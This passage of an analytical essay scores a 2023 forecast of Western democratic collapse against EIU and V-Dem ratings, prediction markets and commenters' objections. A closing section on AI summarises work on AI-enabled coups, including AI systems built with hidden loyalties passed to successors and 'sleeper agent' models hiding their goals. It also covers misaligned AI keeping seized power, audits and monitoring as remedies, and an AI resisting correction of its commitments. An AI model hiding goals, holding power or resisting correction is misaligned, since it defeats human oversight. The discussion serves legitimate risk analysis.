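A commenter on the post had asked what people should expect to see by year five if the forecast was going to come true by year ten. At an even pace, five or six of the 16 countries would have become dictatorships by December 2026. The pace could be uneven, since a government can spend years weakening its opponents before its country's rating crosses a threshold, but the forecast would now need a very large number of countries to become dictatorships in the remaining years.

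The two organisations disagree much more about the trend. EIU found that democracy had stabilised after eight years of decline, with almost three-quarters of countries holding steady or improving. Western Europe's average rose from 8.38 to 8.43, slightly above its 2022 level, the starting point for the commenters' projections. V-Dem counted 44 countries moving toward autocracy, home to a record 41 per cent of the world's people, and only 18 moving toward democracy.

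EIU and V-Dem disagree partly because they measure different periods. EIU's headline finding compares 2025 with 2024. V-Dem adds up small yearly declines into a substantial one, and a country can stay on its list after the decline has slowed. Greece, for example, is still listed, though V-Dem thinks its decline has paused for the past two years. Britain's decline dates from 2020 and Croatia's from 2012, but V-Dem identified both only in its latest report. The two sets of findings could both be right if many countries declined over a decade and then held steady for a year.

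The EIU and V-Dem scores for the United States are harder to reconcile. EIU lowered its score by 0.2 points, to 7.65. V-Dem lowered its score by 0.218 points from the 2023 level, but its scale is a tenth as long, so the fall is proportionally about ten times as large. V-Dem also stopped classifying the country as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years.

EIU's figure is smaller because it averages five categories. The American score for the functioning of government fell from 6.43 to 5.71, its lowest since the index began, but this takes only 0.14 off the average. Civil liberties account for most of the rest of the overall decline. The scores for electoral process and political participation did not change. EIU also credits the courts with limiting the damage. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index gives much more weight to checks on the executive, and its measure of how far Congress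 constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century.

Both organisations found that American elections themselves were largely unaffected through 2025. Under Vance's definition, a fascist dictatorship has no meaningful elections, so neither rating would class the United States as one. EIU wrote that it would be surprised if even a further sharp decline made the country a hybrid regime.

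### How often backsliding ends in breakdown

One of V-Dem's figures seems to support Vance's pessimism about what happens once a democracy starts to decline. Of the 44 countries moving toward autocracy, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and democracy has already broken down in 15 of those 28 (54 per cent). V-Dem concludes that a democracy that begins to decline is more likely to break down than to survive.

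However, the 28 include only declines still under way, so countries that have recovered are missing. V-Dem lists five that recovered before democracy broke down: Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland. Adding them lowers the rate to 15 out of 33, or 45 per cent. South Korea is also missing, because it left the list after its democracy survived President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law in 2024. V-Dem records a decline only once it passes a fairly high threshold, so countries whose decline stops sooner are not counted.

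Other omissions make the 54 per cent figure too low. Russia and Turkey dropped off the list because they had become stable autocracies. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only this year or last, so they have had little time to fail. A reliable rate would require following every democracy from the start of its decline to the end.

Even if V-Dem's list is accurate, it would not make the forecast correct. Seven of Billington's 30 countries are on it: the United States, Britain, Italy, Hungary, Croatia, Slovakia and Slovenia. If all seven became hybrid regimes or worse, Vance would still need nine more for a majority.

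The longer historical record is far more reassuring about rich democracies. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) used it to estimate the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States, and found that risk extremely low, far lower than in any democracy that has failed. It also found that the economic characteristics of existing democracies explain the current rate of backsliding well. But the estimate predates Trump's second term and the fall in the American V-Dem score that came with it. V-Dem has recorded only six larger one-year falls since 2000. Military coups caused five of them, and the Tunisian president's seizure of power from parliament caused the sixth.

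### Vance's predictions and the critics'

*The Dictatorship Problem* contains several narrower predictions that are easier to score than the headline forecast.

| Prediction in June 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Republicans would fairly likely regain power in 2024 | Correct: Trump won, and Republicans took both houses of Congress |
| Trump would bring back Schedule F | Correct: he did so by executive order on his first day, under a new name |
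| Loyalists would replace the officials who had restrained him | Largely correct |
| Trump would leave NATO and end the nuclear guarantee to allies | Had not happened by early 2026 |
| China would then probably invade Taiwan | Had not happened by early 2026 |
| Vox would probably join Spain's government after the July 2023 election | Wrong: Vox lost seats and the Socialists stayed in office |

Vance's forecast was most accurate about how Trump would treat the American state. EIU describes politically motivated firings and resignations across the civil service, and the loss of decades of experience at the FBI and the Justice Department, which Trump has used against his enemies. He pardoned some 1,600 people over the attack on the Capitol. Texas redrew its congressional districts to win Republicans five more seats, which is the first item in Vance's fourth stage. California's Democrats responded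 with a map meant to gain five seats of their own.

The courts resisted more than the essay suggested. After Senator Mark Kelly and other Democrats reminded soldiers not to obey illegal orders, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, tried to reduce Kelly's military rank and pension. According to EIU, the courts blocked this as a violation of free speech. This fits a commenter's observation in 2023 that Trump's own Supreme Court appointees were willing to rule against him.

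Vance also correctly predicted that the far right would keep growing abroad. José Antonio Kast, whom Vance had cited as a warning, won Chile's presidency in December 2025. The EIU reports that far-right parties are still gaining in much of western Europe, that pressure is growing on the cordons that keep them out of power in Germany and France, and that the far right leads the polls for France's 2027 election. But the forecast also depended on these parties dismantling democracy once they had won, and there is little evidence of that in Europe.

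Italy is the best test so far because Giorgia Meloni's far-right government has been in power since 2022. V-Dem now counts Italy among the declining countries and reports growing media bias and self-censorship. It still classes Italy as a liberal democracy, though close to the lower category. Vance would have predicted such a decline, but nothing yet suggests that Italians could not vote Meloni out.

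The critics also have a mixed record. One commenter wrote that Trump's election in 2024 "seems like the kind of thing that might" bring about dictatorship, and offered to bet at 9:1 against. The commenter would have lost if the bet was against Trump winning, but is still ahead if it was against his victory leading to dictatorship.

Another commenter gave a 40 per cent chance that Republicans would control the presidency and both houses in 2025, and a 30 per cent chance that they would "do wild bad stuff" by the end of 2026. Republicans did win control of all three. The second forecast is too vague to score strictly, but many of the people who worried about it would probably count the pardons alone. Neither estimate was a bad miss, since events with a 40 per cent chance happen often, and the commenter had taken the American part of the essay more seriously than most.

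One commenter argued that a candidate of 75 could not get far because a leader needs decades to weaken a democracy. That claim has held up worst. According to V-Dem, declining countries have typically taken about a decade to fall as far as the United States did in one year. The commenter may still be right that building a lasting dictatorship takes longer.

In February 2026 the commenter who lived among conservatives added a note withdrawing their criticism "for obvious reasons" and saying that Vance had turned out to be "more correct than not". That verdict fits Vance's section about the United States, but not the forecast about most Western countries, none of which had crossed either organisation's threshold since 2023.

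### Whether elections still remove such leaders

Poland is the clearest case against Vance's claim that hybrid regimes usually become dictatorships, though it never quite became a hybrid regime. The Law and Justice party had weakened Polish democracy since 2015, but it lost power after the election of October 2023, four months after Vance's post. V-Dem has since recorded a large recovery. Polish democracy remains below its 2015 level because Donald Tusk's government has found some of its predecessor's changes hard to undo.

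Brazil had already voted out Jair Bolsonaro in 2022. The courts later barred him from office and convicted him of attempting a coup. V-Dem also counts Brazil as a recovery, but describes its society as deeply polarised and its 2026 election as decisive for what follows.

Turkey, by contrast, has moved closer to dictatorship. In March 2025 the authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, nearly two years after Vance mistakenly wrote that he had been imprisoned. His jailing weakens the argument that commenters based on the close 2023 election. Erdoğan could perhaps have lost then, but his most likely challenger is now in jail.

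The wider record gives Vance's forecast some support. EIU reports that since its Democracy Index began, 13 countries have fallen from hybrid to authoritarian, while only seven that started as authoritarian have risen to hybrid. But in 2025, four hybrid regimes became flawed democracies and only Angola became authoritarian. In Malawi, one of the four, the president lost an election despite state interference. His party alleged fraud and tried to delay the result, but he conceded after the High Court threw out the complaint.

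Hungary matters more than any of these because it is both one of Vance's models and one of Billington's 30. Before its election of 12 April 2026, EIU thought the opposition Tisza party had its best chance in a generation of beating Viktor Orbán, but still expected his party to "eke out some kind of a win". The 2025 ratings don't cover that election, Brazil's in October 2026 or the American midterms in November. A defeat for Orbán would especially weaken Vance's claim about hardening, since V-Dem had classed his government as autocratic for eight years. The midterms are the first national test of whether the damage to American institutions has spread to elections.

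### Whether the market price is too low

One of the YES bettors on Manifold called the question underpriced. One general reason to agree is that a bet on the end of democracy pays out when the winner is least likely to be able to collect. By then the site might have closed, or a hostile government might have taken control of the index. Another bettor asked how the question would resolve if no humans were left in 2034. So even someone who thought the forecast quite likely to come true might refuse to pay much for a YES share.

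The effect is real but can't plausibly explain a price of 6 per cent. For the price to be that low when the true probability was 50 per cent, the bet would have to be worthless in roughly nine out of ten of the cases in which Vance was right. Hybrid regimes rarely shut down foreign research firms, and EIU is based in London. If the index disappeared, the next best alternative would replace it under Billington's rules.

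On the other hand, long-running bets on unlikely events can easily stay overpriced, because correcting the price earns little. At a price of 6 per cent, a NO share costs 94 and pays 100 in early 2034, a return of less than 1 per cent a year. Bettors who think the chance is far below 6 per cent, as at least one did, therefore have almost no reason to tie up their money until then.

Real-money markets have sometimes underrated authoritarian leaders. Betfair's odds gave Erdoğan a one-in-three chance before he won in 2023, though an outcome with that probability is not very surprising. A play-money question with 90 traders is weaker evidence, whether for or against the forecast. Billington encouraged one sceptic to bid the price down to 1 per cent to start a bidding war, which would have earned Billington more trading bonuses.

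## What the post says about AI, and what others have argued

Near the end of *The Dictatorship Problem*, Vance addresses readers who think AI is the bigger danger. The post came out three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when many people on LessWrong feared that AI might soon kill everyone. Vance calls that view "very reasonable" but gives four reasons to care about dictatorship anyway. All four concern how dictatorship would affect AI. Vance doesn't argue that AI would lead to dictatorship, though other writers have.

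Vance first argues that people who expect powerful AI soon still act as if politics matters. In mid-2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was touring the world to meet heads of state and worrying about the 2024 American election. Vance thought he would hardly bother if he expected politics to be irrelevant within a year. Vance concedes that a "Jupiter Brain" (an imaginary computer the size of a planet) would change everything if it arrived tomorrow, but says few people expect anything so extreme.

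Vance also points out that anyone who works on AI policy has to deal with government officials, and that a fascist government would choose those officials for loyalty instead of competence.

The third reason concerns the job of an aligned AI, one that reliably does what its makers intend. Vance thinks its main task would be to work with existing states to stop anyone from building a deadly virus or a more powerful, unaligned AI. That task is hard but easy to explain. Overthrowing those states instead would be even harder and "much trickier to align". Most people, including most AI developers, would also rightly distrust a plan for an AI dictatorship that had no legitimacy from the start.

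Finally, Vance expects a fascist government to interfere with AI development, much as the pandemic disrupted AI engineers' work despite having nothing to do with AI. Vance cites China's crackdown on its technology industry as an example.

### Objections to the four reasons

One commenter replied that Altman would have good reason to make the tour even if he saw no chance of fascism and expected human-level AI within six months, because talking to governments might reduce the risk of a catastrophe. So the tour is poor evidence about how much dictatorship matters. It does suggest that governments can influence how AI turns out, which Vance's other reasons depend on.

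The same commenter asked why Vance had singled out fascism, arguing that progressive and conservative dictatorships could lead to the same AI disasters and that authoritarianism is easier to define. Another reader answered that hostility to minorities is part of how fascism works, because a scapegoat helps a regime get away with incompetence. But none of Vance's four reasons depends on nationalism or social conservatism, so they would apply equally well to authoritarian governments in general and would then cover more countries.

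The commenter also doubted that choosing officials for loyalty was unique to fascism, or always bad, since a competent enemy of democracy may be more dangerous than a less competent friend. A reader replied that a democratic leader who is betrayed loses an election at worst, while a dictator can lose far more and so values loyalty more highly. The reader said that democratic parties also put loyalty first at times, and gave the examples of Silvio Berlusconi, who had filled his party in Italy with yes-men, and Brexit, which had driven competent politicians out of Britain's Conservatives. But the reader thought that courts, armies and civil services change more slowly.

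The politically motivated firings in the American civil service since 2025 show that these institutions, too, can change fast, even under an elected government, so Vance's point about officials applies well before a country becomes a dictatorship. One commenter added that the end of American democracy would make it much harder for the United States, Britain and the European Union to cooperate on AI, a consequence Vance had not mentioned.

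The point about interference is weaker. The commenter asked whether interfering with AI development was necessarily bad, since nobody knows how a future dictatorship would view it. The question is a problem for Vance, who had just called fear of AI reasonable, because people with that fear might welcome a government that held the industry back. A dictatorship might equally push companies to build weapons and surveillance tools faster. China's crackdown shows that an authoritarian state can disrupt its technology companies, but not whether the disruption would make AI safer.

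### Rulers who no longer need people

Some commenters raised the opposite possibility, that AI would help dictators. One thought economic upheaval from AI might create the kind of chaos in which the Bolsheviks took power. Another wrote that whoever first built an aligned superintelligence could impose even a very extreme minority's views on everyone else. A third linked to an earlier essay about whether democracy would last, which makes the case in much more detail.

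That essay begins by saying that dictatorship was the normal form of government for nearly all of the five thousand or so years that states have existed. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years, roughly as long as ancient Greek democracy lasted before it died out.

To explain the recent change, the essay borrows a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Elites resist democracy because it means giving up power and accepting policies that ordinary people want. They resist less when those policies frighten them less, or when the threat of revolt frightens them more. Industrialisation did both:

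- A government can easily seize a large estate and divide it among farmers. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere.
- Industrial employers benefit from some of what voters ask for, such as tax-funded schools, because they need educated workers.
- Workers in cities can gather in threatening crowds, conscripts can refuse to serve, and unrest does more damage to an economy with long supply chains.

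If machines could do all human work, most of this would reverse. Strikes would be pointless, and a government with an automated army would not need conscripts or soldiers willing to break up protests. Most people might live on welfare, so they would have more reason to vote for radical redistribution, and the rich would gain nothing from educating them. The essay gives about an 80% chance that in a thousand years, if people and states still exist, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies. Its author later said not to take the number too seriously.

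In the main reply, a reader disputed the use of history, noting that many trends have continued after lasting two centuries and that nobody had counted how many reversed. Until someone did, the reader preferred to stay closer to even odds. The author liked the idea of a database of such trends, and also admits in the essay that the theory leaves out culture and cannot explain many historical cases.

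Another difficulty is that the theory explains why elites *grant* democracy, but citizens of a modern democracy already have the vote. They could use it to secure a share of the wealth, and control over the machines, before their labour lost its value. They would have a much better chance if automation took fifty years than if it took five.

Even so, the argument weakens one of the more reassuring claims in the comments on Vance's post. The commenter who cited *The Dictator's Handbook* thought mature democracies were safe because their rulers depend on so many supporters, but a ruler who can replace supporters with machines needs far fewer of them.

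### Taking power with AI

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen quickly. It considers AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. According to the report, the people most likely to use such systems to seize power are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It warns that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

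Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. A leader could remove this check by replacing them with AI systems that obey only the leader. The danger is greatest in the military, where governments competing with other countries might rush autonomous weapons into service without proper safeguards.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order the company's AI workforce to build it into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors. Eventually the armed forces would buy systems that had it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

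A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves. If AI became able to improve itself, one project could get far ahead of its rivals, and whoever ran it could have millions of expert-level AI systems working on a plan to take power. The plotters might not need to control much of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

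Unlike Vance's route, this one needs no charismatic candidate, discontented voters or election victory. The democracy indices might give no warning, because a country could have an excellent score the day before the coup. According to the report, AI will also help with ordinary backsliding. An elected leader could use AI for surveillance and propaganda, and to find weaknesses in the constitution. That would speed up Vance's fourth stage and weaken the objection that an elected leader needs decades to build a dictatorship.

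The report's remedies include audits to detect hidden loyalties, monitoring of what AI systems do, and better security against tampering. One reader worried that a government that feared a coup by the other side might put its own allies in charge of AI companies under the pretext of prevention. Someone replied that only one small group can win that way and it probably won't be yours, so it is better to join with everyone else to prevent any coup. The first reader agreed but doubted that leaders would see this, since both superpowers in the Cold War had propped up dictators whose loyalty was very doubtful.

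Vance's point about officials matters to this dispute because government oversight is one of the report's main safeguards, and it protects much less if the government picks the overseers for loyalty. The report accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argues that some would be hard for one person to undo.

Another objection was that preventing human coups might make things worse. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, and a human takeover only a tenth of it. If a human takeover prevented an AI takeover that would otherwise have had a probability of *p*, it would destroy a tenth of the future's value but save a fraction *p* of it on average. It would therefore do more good than harm whenever *p* was above 10 per cent, and many people who study the risk think it is.

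One reply was that the risks of a human coup and an AI takeover are linked. People who attempt such a coup must trust AI systems with enormous power and can't rely on other humans to supervise them, because most humans would oppose the coup. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power. So if a human ends up in charge, the AI was probably well aligned, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Another participant doubted that a human coup would do much to prevent an AI takeover, because a misaligned AI might keep using a human ruler while it gained more power, and reckless competition between countries might continue. The objection mostly doesn't apply to audits and monitoring, because they guard against both kinds of takeover.

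### When elections go on but stop mattering

Power might also become concentrated without a coup. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) points out that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who do the work and pay the taxes. That reason would disappear if AI companies provided nearly all government revenue.

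In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar described an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins. In this scenario, voters are getting richer and don't object, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

Such elections would arguably not be "meaningful" in Vance's sense, but the regime need not be nationalist or persecute anyone, so it would not be fascist. It might also keep a good score for its electoral process.

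Hadshar is less pessimistic than Vance about ordinary democratic backsliding, and writes that it rarely goes all the way to dictatorship. Power could also stay spread out in a world of advanced AI. Competition might give everyone access to good models, and rivals might catch up with the leading company. Most people who are powerful today would lose from extreme concentration of power, so they have an interest in preventing it.

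A much gloomier 2026 forum essay argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, would by default lead to a de facto world dictatorship, even if it were aligned and even if a democracy built it first. Suppose that DARPA, the American military's research agency, built it and the head of the programme decided to seize power. The ASI could defeat the army if the president sent it, and DARPA could ignore any law Congress passed, so democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the ASI allowed it to.

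The essay describes two ways to avoid this outcome. AI might advance slowly, with many people sharing control and no new system able to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the ASI might protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's liberties. But it would then have to resist attempts to change that commitment, so its makers could not correct a mistake in the commitment.

Readers replied that officials would notice and take control of the project first, and that DARPA would probably hand its ASI to the government anyway. One pointed out that the scientists who built the atomic bomb did not take over the United States. Others expected several competing ASIs instead of one. Rival ASIs would damage the essay's argument most, because it assumes that nobody can resist whoever controls the ASI. The comparison with the bomb is weaker, because a bomb can't run a government or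 replace the people who might refuse to use it. The essay's complaint is that everyone else would depend on the controllers' good behaviour, so predicting that they would behave well doesn't answer it.

### The chance of a permanent dictatorship

80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) points out that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades. War, internal resistance or the death of a leader has usually brought them down. AI might protect a regime from all three by giving it military superiority, detecting dissent early, and continuing to enforce a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies.

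80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance that a totalitarian regime will come to dominate all or much of the world in roughly the next century, and then entrench itself for millennia or forever, at below 1 per cent. The calculation, which it calls highly simplified, assumes that a dictator who had the technology and tried to establish such a regime would succeed 5 per cent of the time. Nobody has a good basis for that number, and raising it to 25 per cent would make the final estimate five times as high.

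Other estimates differ widely, partly because they cover different outcomes. The economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. *David Althaus's Shortform* quotes an earlier 80,000 Hours figure of about 1 in 30,000 for a regime that controls the world indefinitely. Althaus thought it considerably more likely that a totalitarian regime would control some significant part of humanity's future.

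These figures have little bearing on Vance's forecast, which does not require a dictatorship to take over the world or last forever. Franco's regime ended soon after he died in 1975, so it would not count towards the 1 per cent, but Vance uses it as an example of how bad an ordinary dictatorship can be.
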